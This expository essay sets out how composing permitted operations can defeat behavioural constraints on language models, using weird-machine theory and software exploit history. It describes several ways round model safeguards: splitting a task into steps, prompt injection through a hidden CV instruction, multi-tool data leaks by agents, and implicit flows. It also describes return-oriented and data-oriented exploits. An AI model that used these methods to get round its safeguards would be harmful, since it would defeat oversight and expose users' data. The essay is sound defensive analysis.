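# Language models as weird machines and what that means for behavioural constraints

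## Behavioural constraints on language models and the problem of composition

A behavioural constraint on a language model is a rule that the model should not produce certain kinds of output or take certain kinds of action. Developers train models to follow these rules or enforce them with filters. Most of the rules name one behaviour at a time, such as giving instructions for a nerve agent or sending a customer database to a stranger. *Composition* means combining operations so that the output of one becomes the input of the next. Composition is a problem for these rules because a person can ask a model for several permitted things in turn and end up with something the model would have declined to provide all at once. Computer security researchers have a theory of a related problem in ordinary software, where attackers build unintended computers, or *weird machines*, out of a program's own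 operations.

### What a language model is and how developers restrict it

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next *token* (a word or a piece of a word), picks one, appends it and repeats. The model learns to do this in pre-training, without programmers writing the rules. Developers run a vast body of text through it while an algorithm adjusts its *weights*, the strengths of the connections inside it, to reduce its mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. Post-training then adapts the model to a particular use. Developers increasingly build *AI agents*, which combine a model with software that turns its output into actions, such as opening files, searching the web or sending email.

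Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse or redirect harmful requests. In the main method, people rate the model's outputs and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. Developers supplement this with adversarial training, in which they construct inputs that make the model misbehave, then train it to handle those inputs properly. Both methods give the model a tendency rather than an explicit rule in the program, and that tendency does not always extend to situations unlike the training examples. For instance, some research reviewed by Bengio and colleagues found that chatbots were more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are scarce in the training data.

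A classifier is an external check, either a separate model or a probe on the main model's internal activity, that labels text as harmful or harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair built at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The researchers listed categories of permitted and restricted content, had a language model generate examples of each, and trained the classifiers on the examples. One classifier reads the incoming prompt, and the other reads the answer token by token as it appears and can cut it off partway. In automated tests with attacks that were not in the classifiers' training data, the guarded model refused over 95% of attempts, against 14% for the same model without classifiers. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and the share of ordinary traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points.

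Any filter must also use either a *denylist*, which blocks only what is listed, or an *allowlist*, which permits only what is listed. An omission is more alarming in a denylist, where it lets something dangerous through, than in an allowlist, where it blocks something useful. Restrictions on a general-purpose assistant tend to resemble a denylist because people use the assistant largely for tasks that nobody listed in advance.

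### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training or filters were meant to prevent. Most jailbreaks work on some questions and fail on others. A *universal jailbreak* is a single strategy that works on most forbidden questions in a domain. Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks because a novice attempting a long and dangerous technical process needs help at many points and cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one, so an attack that works only occasionally is of limited use.

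According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the success rate of such attacks has been falling but remains relatively high, and users can still sometimes obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Rephrasing works when the model fails to recognise the harmful request in its new wording, but breaking a task into steps can work even when the model correctly classifies each step as harmless.

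In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter uses a model to score job applications, and an applicant's CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it. The recruiter is the victim and may never see the text. David C compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers learned to prevent SQL injection by marking user input as data, so that the database engine cannot interpret it as a command. A language model has no such marking to enforce, because it receives both instructions and data as tokens and predicts the next token from them. David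 C therefore thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and warns against denylists of known attack phrases because attackers can keep rewording them.

### What a constraint can attach to

A rule can apply to a single operation, such as an agent calling the email tool or a program joining two strings. It can also apply to the request as worded, which is what a model judges when it has been trained to refuse certain questions. The third option is to apply the rule to the final result, however it was reached.

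The choice matters even within one exchange. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two requests for the same hazardous technical details, both made to o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse harmful requests. o3 declined the request that sounded more malicious and answered the other in full. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, responded by moving the constraint from the request to the answer. During training, each answer receives a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the model's reward is their product, *r* = *h* × *s*. A seriously unsafe answer has *s* = 0, so it earns no reward, however helpful it is and however innocent the question sounded. OpenAI used this training for GPT-5.

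But "result" here means one answer. If the harm arises only when someone combines five answers, each one can deserve a safety score of 1.

### A string machine with one forbidden output

A machine with no language model in it makes the difficulty easier to see. Suppose it knows two letters, *a* and *b*, and has numbered cells that start out empty. It can do three things:

- STORE puts one letter into a cell.
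- JOIN takes the contents of two cells, in order, and writes them as one string into another cell.
- BRANCH compares two cells and jumps to a given line of the program if they are equal.

When the program ends, the machine prints cell 3. The only forbidden output is the string *ab*. To enforce this, a step-by-step check reads each line before it runs and halts the program if the line uses an unknown operation or contains *ab*. The example program has three lines.

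| Line | Instruction | Step-by-step check | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | STORE *a* in cell 1 | pass | cell 1 holds *a* |
| 2 | STORE *b* in cell 2 | pass | cell 2 holds *b* |
| 3 | JOIN cells 1 and 2 into cell 3 | pass | cell 3 holds *ab* |

Every line passes and the machine prints *ab*.

A more careful check that still reads only one line at a time would do no better, because whether line 3 produces the forbidden output depends on what lines 1 and 2 stored. The same line 3 also appears in harmless programs. It produces *ba* if the letters in lines 1 and 2 are swapped, and *aa* if both lines store *a*. Since the check must treat line 3 the same way in all these programs, it can either block the line everywhere, which also stops the machine from producing *ba*, *aa* and *bb*, or allow it everywhere, which lets the machine produce *ab*.

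Reading the whole program before running it is an alternative that works for the three lines above, but it works less well once the user can fill a cell while the program runs. The program can then BRANCH on that cell and print *ba* for one user and *ab* for another, so reading it in advance establishes only that *ab* is possible.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a version of this for AI systems assembled from parts. The smallest case has three capabilities, *u*₁, *u*₂ and a forbidden *f*, and one rule: whoever holds both *u*₁ and *u*₂ gains *f*. If one agent has only *u*₁ and another has only *u*₂, testing them separately finds both safe because neither can reach *f* alone, but together they reach it immediately. Spera grants that the observation is old and that security researchers have spent decades studying how privileges combine. The paper also reports that, of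 900 recorded runs in which AI systems used several tools, 42.6% contained a step that needed more than one earlier result at the same time. This figure measures how common the structure is in ordinary work, not how often it leads to harm.

### Three repairs

For the string machine to print *ab*, a joining operation has to exist, an *a* and a *b* have to reach it in that order, and the machine has to release the output. Blocking any one of these prevents the machine from printing *ab*.

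One way to stop the machine from producing *ab* is to **remove an operation**. Without JOIN, it cannot produce *ab* or any other two-letter string. Removing the letter *b* instead is slightly less restrictive, because the machine can still produce *aa*. Removing BRANCH does not prevent *ab*, since the three-line program never used it, and leaves the machine unable to respond to input. The equivalent for a language model is removing a skill or a body of knowledge, by filtering the training data or by later "unlearning". Bengio and colleagues report that such methods can make models substantially safer but sacrifice some legitimate uses, and that current unlearning methods are often not robust.

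**Inspect the result.** The machine compares cell 3 with *ab* just before printing. This is the best repair in the toy case because it blocks only the forbidden string. But it depends on knowing how the reader will interpret the output. A user who reads from right to left can have the machine print *ba*. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in Anthropic's earlier classifiers, where some attacks produced answers that looked harmless unless read with the question. It addresses the problem with an *exchange classifier*, which judges a model's answer together with its prompt. A user can also run the machine twice, get *a* from one run and *b* from the other, and write them side by side on paper, which no inspection of either output would catch.

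**One option is to restrict which values may be joined.** The machine records which letters went into each value, and JOIN halts if the left-hand value contains an *a* and the right-hand value contains a *b*. This blocks *ab* and keeps *ba*, *aa* and *bb*. It also blocks *aab* and every other longer string with a *b* after an *a*, although nobody had forbidden those.

Working systems of this last type exist for AI agents. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, start from an agent that reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarises the two together and emails the summary to a distribution list. The agent has permission for each of the four calls, and confidential salaries have left the company. In ChainCaps every value carries a *budget*, the set of destinations it may still reach. When a tool *t* combines values *x*₁ to *x*ₖ into a new value *y*,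 the new budget is

B(*y*) = Pass(*t*) ∩ B(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ B(*x*ₖ),

where Pass(*t*) is the most that the tool's declared policy allows. Since the rule only ever intersects budgets, a value can lose destinations along the way but cannot gain any. If the salaries may appear only on the user's screen, so may the summary. The researchers tried this with five models on 82 tasks, 56 of them attacks. The attacks succeeded in 25–68% of runs without ChainCaps, depending on the model, and in 0–4.8% with it, while the agents still completed 96–100% of the ordinary tasks.

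These figures assume that someone has correctly specified what each source and tool may do. In a separate test, the system blocked every attack when it used descriptions written by experts and 27.3% of attacks when it used naive descriptions.

BRANCH allows a subtler way around a rule. Suppose cell 9 holds a protected letter, and nothing from cell 9 may enter a JOIN. A program can store its own *a*, branch on whether cell 9 equals it, and, if they match, use its own *a* in the JOIN. The records don't link that *a* to cell 9. Security researchers call this an implicit flow. Jiang and colleagues exclude implicit flows through a model's hidden state from their guarantees.

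### The question and four answers to it

Most of the disagreement over behavioural constraints is about which of these repairs works for a language model. The string machine's three operations are easy to list. A language model will translate, summarise, compare and substitute on request, and nobody has a complete list of what else it will do. However, it can often infer the purpose of a request, which the string machine cannot.

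The question is whether a set of restrictions on individual behaviours still works when an attacker can choose how to combine the permitted operations. It works in the strict sense if no sequence of permitted operations produces a forbidden result. It works in the practical sense if finding such a sequence takes more resources than the attacker has or is willing to use, so restrictions that fail in the strict sense can still be worth having.

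One view is that rules about single behaviours cannot constrain what those behaviours combine to do, because a model that performs enough basic operations on request is in effect programmable. Another is that a capable model can judge what the steps add up to. Output-centred training rests on this hope, as does OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), which asks the company's models to use good judgement in situations that their instructions do not address. Cunningham and colleagues, among others who favour classifiers, argue that in practice a check on the whole exchange can make successful attacks rare and difficult. The remaining view is that the limits belong outside the model, in ordinary program code that restricts what any output can do. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) argues that one should "make the *medium* safe" and stop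 relying on the model to be trustworthy.

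## What a weird machine is

A weird machine is an unintended computer inside a program. It arises when a program enters a condition its designer never planned for and keeps running, so its ordinary operations work on data that no longer means what the designer assumed. Anyone who supplies the program's input can then steer those operations. A weird machine in the strict sense requires a departure from the program's specification, and much of the theory is about how to define that departure. The string machine that printed *ab* does not qualify, because it stored, joined and printed exactly as its designer specified.

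### Where the idea came from

The term "weird machine" first appeared in a 2009 talk by Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, according to *What are Weird Machines?*, a Dartmouth web page that collects the literature. In *Hacking & Computer Science*, the slides for a shorter 2010 version of the talk, Bratus described the idea as "One intended machine, endless weird machines". On this view, an *exploit*, the input an attacker crafts to take advantage of a flaw, is code that runs on a weird machine.

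*Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) traces the idea through some fifteen years of attackers' own articles and mailing-list posts. The history starts with the *buffer overflow*, in which a program copies input into a block of memory too small for it and the surplus overwrites whatever lies beyond. That often includes the return address, which tells the processor where to continue when the current function ends. Early attackers put their own machine instructions into the input and changed the return address to point at them. The target program carried out the rest of the attack itself, since its copying loop delivered the data and its normal return step transferred control, but readers at the time concentrated on the injected instructions. In 1997 Solar Designer showed that attackers could leave out their own instructions, because the code libraries already in memory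 contained what they needed. By 2000 others were chaining several pieces of existing code, a method later known as return-oriented programming, and Gerardo Richarte had described a way to write almost any program like this.

Attackers also borrowed an operation from memory allocators, the routines that hand out and reclaim blocks of memory. One well-known allocator kept its list of free blocks as links stored between the blocks. An attacker who used an overflow to overwrite those links could make the allocator write a chosen value to a chosen address when it later updated the list. Bratus and colleagues call such an effect a *weird instruction*. No line of the program was meant to perform it, but an attacker who can trigger it reliably can use it as one step in a longer program.

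They also argue that an exploit is a kind of proof. It shows by example that the target can perform a computation its owners believed impossible, and others can check this by running it. Such beliefs can also go out of date. When email was plain text, experts laughed at a hoax warning that reading a certain message would harm the computer. The experts were right until email programs began to run code contained in messages.

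Thomas Dullien, a security researcher who also publishes as Halvar Flake, took up the term in the same year in *Exploitation and state machines* (Dullien, 2011), which defined exploitation as "setting up, instantiating, and programming the weird machine" and described the idea as folklore that experienced exploit writers shared but had not written down. Most inputs to a corrupted program crash it, but it can still be programmed, much as people program ordinary processors even though most instructions at any given moment would cause a crash.

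### What LangSec added

Len Sassaman and Meredith Patterson, two of Bratus's co-authors, were meanwhile developing *language-theoretic security*, or LangSec, which looks for the origin of weird machines in the code that reads input. LangSec treats the valid inputs of any program as a *formal language*, a set of strings that follow stated rules. A *parser* is the code that checks whether a string belongs to the set and works out its structure. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) argues that many exploits succeed because programmers write parsers ad hoc, and that a program should reject any input outside its language before acting on it.

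They use SQL injection as a practical example. Dejector, a tool from 2005, takes a set of known-good database queries and derives a small grammar that generates only queries with the same structure. It rejects all other queries. This creates an allowlist of structures, so nobody has to list the attacks. The method depends on using exactly the same grammar as the database. Sassaman and colleagues criticise several later tools for using an approximation, because an attacker can exploit the differences between it and the database's grammar.

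LangSec also explains when such checking is possible. Formal languages form a hierarchy in which more expressive languages need more powerful parsers. For the most expressive ones, whether a string belongs to the language is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case. Whether two parsers accept the same language is already undecidable for much less expressive languages. This makes it hard to combine components safely, because programs that exchange messages need to parse them the same way.

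Sassaman and colleagues illustrate this with web certificates, the documents used to confirm a site's identity. An attacker requests a certificate for a name made up of PayPal's address, an invisible null character and the attacker's own domain. The issuing authority reads the whole name as the attacker's and signs the certificate. A browser that treats the null character as the end of the name reads only PayPal's address. Both parsers may be correct by their own conventions, so testing them separately might well find nothing wrong. Sassaman and colleagues advise designers to keep input languages simple enough that someone can verify the parsers agree.

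### The intended machine

In the 2017 preprint *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, Dullien set out to replace the loose and varying uses of "weird machine", including LangSec's, with definitions. Dullien starts from the point that defining a bug requires saying what the program would have done without bugs, and calls this bug-free version the *intended finite-state machine*. A finite-state machine has a fixed set of states and moves between them according to its input. Because real computers have finite memory, any real program can be described this way, although the number of states may be enormous and the designer has usually never written them down.

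The programmer has only a general-purpose computer and writes a program to make it behave like the intended machine. Dullien calls software an *emulator* for the intended machine, possibly a faulty one.

The specification also includes *security properties*, which are statements that must hold about the machine's sequences of states, inputs and outputs, such as "nobody obtains a secret without its password". They separate malfunctions that matter for security from mere nuisances. The attacker always tries to make one of these statements false.

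### Sane, transitory and weird states

One state of the intended machine may correspond to many states of the computer. A set of three stored passwords, for instance, is the same set in whatever order they sit in memory. Dullien writes γ for the mapping from each intended state to all the computer states that can represent it, and α for the mapping back. Many computer states represent nothing, so α is undefined for them. This divides all possible states of the computer into three groups that do not overlap:

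- In a *sane state*, α is defined, so the computer's memory represents some state of the intended machine.
- A *transitory state* occurs partway through an intended step. Whatever input comes next, the computer will finish the step and reach the intended sane state before it produces any output.
- A *weird state* is any other state.

Suppose a program stores a password and then the secret that goes with it. Between the two writes, memory holds the new password and an old secret. This combination matches no intended state, but it is transitory because the program is about to write the new secret and nobody outside can see or disturb the memory before it does. If the program could stop there and answer a query, the state would be weird.

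Programming mistakes are probably the most common cause of weird states, but hardware faults can also cause them. For example, Rowhammer is a defect in memory chips that lets bits flip in cells no program has accessed. A program can also be corrupted on disk before it runs.

### Sending input as a form of programming

People usually think of a program as a list of instructions and of input as the data it works on. Dullien describes the same process from outside. The computer may execute thousands of instructions between one input and the next, but an outsider sees only a state, an input and a new state. If we treat everything between two inputs as a single step, each input selects one transformation of the computer's memory, just as an instruction does for a processor. A sequence of inputs is then a program, the set of possible inputs is the instruction set, and the code determines what each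 instruction does.

The developer and the attacker each call what they control the program and everything else the data, and the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent. As long as the software works, it makes no practical difference which one we use. Someone who types a password into a server is programming it, but every program they can write this way ends in a state the designer approved. Once the server is in a weird state, the same inputs can lead to states that nobody has considered.

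### The weird machine and its programs

Formally, the intended machine is a seven-part tuple, (*Q*, *i*, *F*, Σ, Δ, δ, σ). Dullien defines the weird machine as a tuple of the same form, but with different values.

| Part | Intended machine | Weird machine |
|---|---|---|
| States | *Q*, the states the designer planned | the weird states of the computer |
| Starting state | *i* | *q*ᵢₙᵢₜ, the first weird state the attacker reaches |
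| Final states | *F* | all sane and transitory states |
| Input alphabet | Σ | Σ′, which may differ from Σ |
| Output alphabet | Δ | Δ′, which may differ from Δ |
| Transition function | δ, the designer's rules | δ′, what the code for those rules does to weird states |
| Output function | σ | σ′, what that code prints in weird states |

The sane and transitory states count as final because the weird machine stops when the computer reaches one of them and the program resumes emulating the intended machine. The problem may then have cleared itself up, or the program may be running normally on data that the attacker has altered.

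Nobody designed this computer to be programmable. Its instructions are often extremely awkward to use, and the attacker has to work out what each one does from the code and the starting state. Neither the attacker nor the defender knows its state space or computational power in advance.

To exploit a vulnerability, an attacker chooses a suitable sane state, moves the computer from it into a weird state, and then sends inputs that violate a security property. An exploit is a program for the weird machine that achieves this violation. There are probably infinitely many such programs for any one vulnerability.

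### A server that keeps secrets

Dullien's running example is a server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of passwords and secrets, all nonzero 32-bit numbers. If a user sends a new password with a secret, the server stores the pair. If the password is already stored, the server prints the stored secret and deletes the pair. The server returns 0 for invalid requests and for new pairs that arrive when memory is full.

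The security property is that an attacker can do no better than guess. Dullien makes this exact with a game. The attacker fixes a strategy and interacts with the server for *n*₁ steps. The defender stores a randomly chosen password and secret. The attacker then has another *n*₂ steps. The property holds if

P(the server prints the defender's secret to the attacker) ≤ (*n*₁ + *n*₂) / 2³²,

which is one guess per step among about 4.3 billion possible passwords.

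The attacker can also halt the server once, at any moment, flip a single bit of memory and let it continue. They can't flip bits in the first seven memory cells, which stand for the processor's registers. Real attackers can seldom halt a program wherever they like, but a program that resists this attacker also resists weaker ones. Dullien chose this model for convenience and notes that stronger attackers exist.

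#### The linked-list version leaks

One implementation stores each pair in three neighbouring cells, which hold the password, the secret and a *link* (the address of the next entry). The server finds entries by following the links. It keeps one linked list for entries in use and another for free space.

The attacker first stores and retrieves a few pairs of their own, until one of them sits in memory directly in front of the defender's. This is all legitimate use, and the server is still in a sane state. Then the attacker flips one bit in a link to this neighbouring entry. The flip raises the address by one, so the server starts reading the entry one cell too late.

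| Contents of the cell | attacker's password | attacker's secret | link | defender's password | defender's secret | link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role before the flip | password | secret | link | password | secret | link |
| Role after the flip | none | password | secret | link | unchanged | unchanged |

The attacker now sends their own stored secret as if it were a password. The server finds a match, prints the neighbouring link as the secret and deletes what it takes to be the entry. To delete an entry, the server writes the address of the next free entry into the link cell, which in this misaligned entry holds the defender's password. The address, 12 in Dullien's diagram, replaces that password, so the attacker sends 12 and receives the defender's secret.

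It took two inputs after the flip, and the server ran only code that its programmer had written.

#### The array version does not

The other implementation keeps the pairs in one long row. To find a password, the server goes through the row from a fixed start to a fixed end, two cells at a time. Dullien proves that the bit flip is of no significant use here by showing that anything an attacker achieves with the flip, another attacker could achieve without it in at most 10,000 extra steps.

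A flip can affect stored pairs in only a few ways. It may change one bit of a password or a secret. If the pair belongs to the attacker, an imitator can retrieve it and store the altered version instead. If it belongs to the defender, the attacker does not know the password before or after the flip. A flip may also turn a password into zero, which the server treats as an empty slot. An imitator can get the same result by retrieving the pair, which empties the slot.

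Two kinds of bit flip lead to weird states. One makes two pairs share a password, which the intended machine never allows. An imitator can store the second pair under a spare password that neither side ever uses, and will see everything the bit-flipping attacker sees. The other turns a secret into 0, so the server prints 0 when someone asks for it, but anyone can get a 0 by sending an invalid request. *Understanding the fundamentals of attacks* (Dullien, 2016), a lecture on the same example, also covers flips in empty slots. The server then either prints a meaningless 0 and clears the slot, or overwrites the stray value when the next pair arrives, and neither outcome reveals anything.

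The figure of 10,000 comes from the order in which the server fills its memory. A new pair goes into the first empty slot, so an imitator who needs a particular slot may have to store up to 4,999 dummy pairs in front of it and then remove them, which takes up to 9,998 steps. The flip therefore gives the attacker at most about 10,000 extra guesses, which adds less than three in a million to the chance of success. The proof assumes that the array version is secure when nobody corrupts memory. It also relies on a list of what a flip can do, which Dullien leaves readers to check against the program's 45 lines.

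#### What the data structure changes

Both versions implement the same intended machine and face the same attacker, but they differ in what a corrupted number can do. In the array, a cell's position determines whether it holds a password or a secret, and the server calculates positions from constants in its code and a counter in a protected cell. The server compares, prints and overwrites the numbers in the exposed cells, but it never uses them to calculate which cell to access next.

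In the linked list, some of the exposed numbers are addresses. Changing one changes which cells the server treats as passwords, so the server can read the attacker's data as its own bookkeeping, or its bookkeeping as data. Protecting the cells that hold the starting points of both lists does not prevent this, because the links between entries are still exposed.

Dullien calls this feature *indirection* and reports that it is very hard to control when writing unexploitable programs. Theorists distinguish machines that can use a stored number as an address from those that cannot, and Dullien wonders whether something similar applies here, but one pair of programs is not enough to settle the question.

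### What follows for defenders

Dullien concludes that when attackers have enough time to prepare an exploit, "non-exploitability is the exception, not the rule". The linked-list server, a 66-line program that does almost nothing, supports this by showing how little complexity an attacker needs. But one example cannot show how common such programs are, and the general claim rests more on experience. In several well-known cases, including flaws in the Sendmail mail program and the Apache web server, much of the security community believed that attackers could not exploit a memory error, until someone did. Such cases are hard to judge because showing that a flaw is harmless means showing that no harmful program exists for a computer nobody has programmed before.

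Another conclusion is that *control-flow integrity*, which keeps a program on the execution paths its code allows, doesn't protect a secret that those paths can reveal. Both versions of the server had perfect control-flow integrity, and one of them still leaked. Attackers like to seize control of the execution path because they can then program the processor, whose instructions are clearly documented, instead of the weird machine, but they don't always need to. Perfect control-flow integrity does stop a program from making arbitrary requests to the operating system out of their normal order, which may be worth having.

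In the 2017 preprint, Dullien is also sceptical of defences that break one particular way of exploiting a flaw. He writes that blocking a technique is "akin to blacklisting a particular programming language idiom". Programmers who lose an idiom usually find another way to write the same thing, unless the idiom was essential. The attacker has to do extra work to find a new method, but perhaps only once, because the method will work again on the same target. According to the 2016 lecture, attackers also build up libraries of such methods for programs they attack often. Dullien prefers defences that detect corruption or large classes of weird states and shut the program down at once, whatever the attacker planned to do with them.

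Dullien's array version shows that a useful program can provably withstand an attacker who can corrupt memory. Such a program may enter weird states, but every weird state that a given attacker can reach leads back to a harmless sane one. This differs from correctness, which means that the program has no path of its own into a weird state, though a hardware fault can still put it into one. The guarantee of unexploitability holds only for the stated attacker and security property. The array version also gives up the speed that the linked list was meant to provide. When Dullien wrote, it was an open question which data structures can offer this resistance and how much they slow a program down.

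*How Exploits Impact Computer Science Theory*, a later commentary in *Communications of the ACM*, is more pessimistic. It treats exploitability as a property of whole systems, with programmer error as only one of many ways to reach the same weird machine. Its main evidence comes from processors, where researchers have built general-purpose computation out of the side effects of speed optimisations. Dullien's proof about the array server shows that at least one program is not exploitable by at least one kind of attacker, but it assumes an idealised processor without those optimisations, so it does not address the commentary's point about real hardware.

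### Why Turing-completeness is the wrong test

A system is *Turing-complete* if, given unlimited memory, it could perform any computation that a computer can. Academic papers on attack techniques often present Turing-completeness as evidence of a technique's power. Dullien calls this a misuse of the term. A system such as a spreadsheet can be Turing-complete by design and still be secure. A designer can easily specify an intended machine that simulates two counters, which is enough for Turing-completeness, and users can then run any computation on it without violating any security property.

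The test also misses attacks that need no general-purpose computation. The attack on the linked-list server used none, needed two inputs after the flip, and broke the only property that mattered. The string machine likewise printed *ab* without using BRANCH. An attacker has to demonstrate a violation of a security property. Dullien suggests that someone who wants to show more should demonstrate that the technique can violate every possible security property. Turing-complete computation is enough for that only if it can operate on arbitrary memory.

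### The limits of the definition

*Weird Machines, Exploitability, and Provable Unexploitability* (Dullien, 2018), the abstract of a talk on the work, focuses on memory corruption. The approach extends to many other programming mistakes, but not to side channels (leaks through timing and other physical effects), weaknesses in protocols, or security problems that are "present by design". For example, if a server's specification requires it to give secrets to anyone who asks, a server that does so may be badly designed, but it contains no weird machine because it stays in a sane state throughout.

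The definition also needs an intended machine to compare the program with, and few developers have written one down. *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (2019) proposes using the source program, which does exist in writing, as the standard instead. A compiler translates the source program into instructions for the processor. Under this definition, a weird machine exists when an exploit makes the translated program behave in a way that no surrounding code in the source language could have produced. This excludes mistakes in the source program itself, such as comparing a password with the wrong value, because source-level code can trigger them too. Both definitions need an authoritative account of what the system was supposed to do, and it is not obvious what would serve as one for a language model.

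## What happened when software defenders removed gadgets

A *gadget* is a piece of legitimate existing functionality that an attacker reuses as one step of an unintended computation, and a *gadget chain* is a sequence of gadgets that together do something none of them does alone. For about two decades, defenders of ordinary software have tried to delete gadgets, block them by name or stop attackers from connecting them. If Dullien is right that blocking an exploit technique resembles blacklisting a programming idiom, most of this effort should have failed. The published results largely support this prediction. Some of the restrictions made attacks considerably harder, but the most successful defences did not target gadgets.

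### Forbidding injected code

As the security firm Trail of Bits recounts in *The Good, the Bad, and the Weird*, Windows NT in 1995 let a program execute any memory it could read, including its data, so instructions injected by early exploits would run. Defenders responded with a rule called W⊕X ("write xor execute"), which lets a program write to a region of memory or execute what is in it, but never both. Intel and AMD added support for the rule to their processors, and versions of Windows, Linux and OpenBSD enforced it.

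W⊕X did not stop attackers from reusing library code, a technique Solar Designer had used in 1997. Shacham (2007), in *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone*, gives two reasons defenders still thought W⊕X was worth having. An attacker who reused functions could apparently only call them one after another, without branching, and a library's maintainers could remove the functions attackers found most useful.

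Shacham showed that neither limit was real. *Return-oriented programming* chains together fragments of two or three instructions, each ending in a return instruction. A return makes the processor fetch its next address from the stack, where a program keeps its return addresses, so whoever controls the stack decides which fragment runs next. Shacham took fragments from the standard C library, which nearly every Unix program loads. They covered reading and writing memory, arithmetic, logic and conditional jumps, which is enough for any computation. The attack calls no functions, so removing functions from the library does not stop it.

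Many of these fragments are accidental. Instructions for Intel's x86 processors vary in length and follow one another without gaps, so a processor that starts one byte late reads different instructions. Shacham compares this to English without spaces, in which a reader can find "dress" inside "address" and "head" across the two words in "the address". In the part of the library that Shacham examined, 5,483 bytes had the value that means "return", but only 3,429 were real return instructions.

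A modified compiler could avoid the stray return bytes, though this would add complexity and reduce efficiency. But an attacker could still start in the middle of one instruction and run on to a real return. The attacker could also use the processor's three other return instructions, or some fragments that end in a jump.

Some processors use instructions that all have the same length and fixed positions, so an attacker cannot start execution in the middle of one. Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues still built a full set of gadgets on such a processor in *Return-Oriented Programming*, and by 2011 other researchers had extended the method to four more processor families. Several proposed defences looked for the technique's characteristic use of return instructions, but researchers soon developed a variant that used none.

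Roemer and colleagues trace the failure to an assumption that keeping out malicious code also keeps out malicious computation. They note that in practice, an attacker on most systems needs only a short chain of existing code to switch off the memory protection, and can then run injected instructions as before. Building the whole attack from fragments of existing code becomes important where nobody can switch the protection off, as on the iPhone and one model of voting machine.

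### Restricting the paths between pieces of code

*Control-flow integrity* leaves the gadgets in place and restricts how execution can move between them. Programs often jump to an address held in memory, for example when a function returns to the code that called it. A tool works out the legitimate destinations for each such jump in advance and records them in a control-flow graph. The defence halts the program if it attempts a jump that isn't in the graph. Roemer and colleagues recommended this approach because, unlike W⊕X, it came with a security proof.

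The proof guarantees only that the program stays on the map, so a loose map gives little protection. *Control-Flow Bending* (Carlini, Barresi and colleagues, 2015) tested a fairly loose policy on a very small vulnerable program. The policy cut the number of gadgets an attacker could reach from 128,929 to 1,462 (98.86%), but five of the remaining gadgets were enough to run any code the attacker liked. Such percentages are a poor measure of security because an attacker needs only a handful of gadgets.

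The researchers then considered the strictest fixed map possible, which allows a jump only if some harmless run of the program makes the same jump. They knew of no way to build such a map, but they checked by hand that each jump in their attacks also occurs in normal use, so that nobody could blame the results on a weak implementation.

Even this ideal map doesn't record what the program has done so far. If a program calls one function from a hundred places, the map allows the function to return to any of them, although only one is correct at a given moment. The step-by-step check on the string machine had the same problem with JOIN. A *shadow stack* provides the missing record by keeping a protected second copy of the return addresses, and the program may return only to an address that matches the copy.

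Carlini and colleagues tested six real programs and found that powerful attacks remained possible on five. In the sixth, the Apache web server, control-flow integrity made the flaw useless before the attacker gained anything. For two of the five, the researchers could not reproduce the public exploit, so they assumed that an attacker could write to memory. If the same is assumed for all six, an attacker could run arbitrary code in every program without a shadow stack and in three with one, and could still read out the program's memory in all six.

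How much control-flow integrity protects a program depends on what the program normally does. The web server nginx splits its work between a master process, which can launch other programs, and worker processes, which handle requests. With a shadow stack, no legitimate path leads from a worker to the code that launches programs, so an attacker inside a worker could not reach that code. The file-sharing client smbclient contains an interpreter that carries out whatever file commands its user types. An attacker who controls its memory can issue any of those commands while staying on legitimate paths, and the researchers concluded that control-flow integrity added essentially nothing.

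### Attacks that leave the path alone

Hu, Shinde and colleagues (2016) went further in *Data-Oriented Programming*. Their attacks leave every jump address untouched and corrupt only the data that a program works on. Suppose a server adds the size of each incoming message to a running total. An attacker who can overwrite the addresses of both numbers can make the same line of code add any number in memory to any other. If the attacker can also keep a loop running, they can perform a sequence of these operations, using new input to choose the operands on each pass. As in the attack on Dullien's linked-list server, the program executes only its own code, in an order that its own logic allows.

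The researchers searched nine programs automatically and found 7,518 such gadgets, along with 5,052 loops that might connect them. Eight of the nine programs had the gadgets needed to simulate arbitrary computation. However, a particular flaw gives access to only some of a program's gadgets. Starting from one known flaw in each program, the researchers could reach 1,273 gadgets in total. In bitcoind, the Bitcoin server program, they could reach none, because the flaw exposed only the local variables of a single function.

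Turning gadgets into an attack also took a lot of manual work. Hu and colleagues confirmed that two of the programs, the file server ProFTPD and the network analyser Wireshark, could support any computation. They built three complete attacks, one of which needed more than 700 exchanges with the server. All three worked even with W⊕X switched on and the operating system loading code at unpredictable addresses. So control-flow defences made attackers' work harder, since a data-oriented gadget has to lie on a path the program really takes and a return-oriented one does not, but they did not protect the data. In a later survey, *Exploitation Techniques for Data-Oriented Attacks*, Jaeger, Asokan, Yao and others still judged that defenders had not adequately addressed the threat.

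### Deleting unused code

*Debloating* tools remove code that a program's users do not need, such as support for obsolete file formats. This is like taking JOIN away from the string machine. For some years, researchers cited the drop in gadgets as evidence that the tools improved security.

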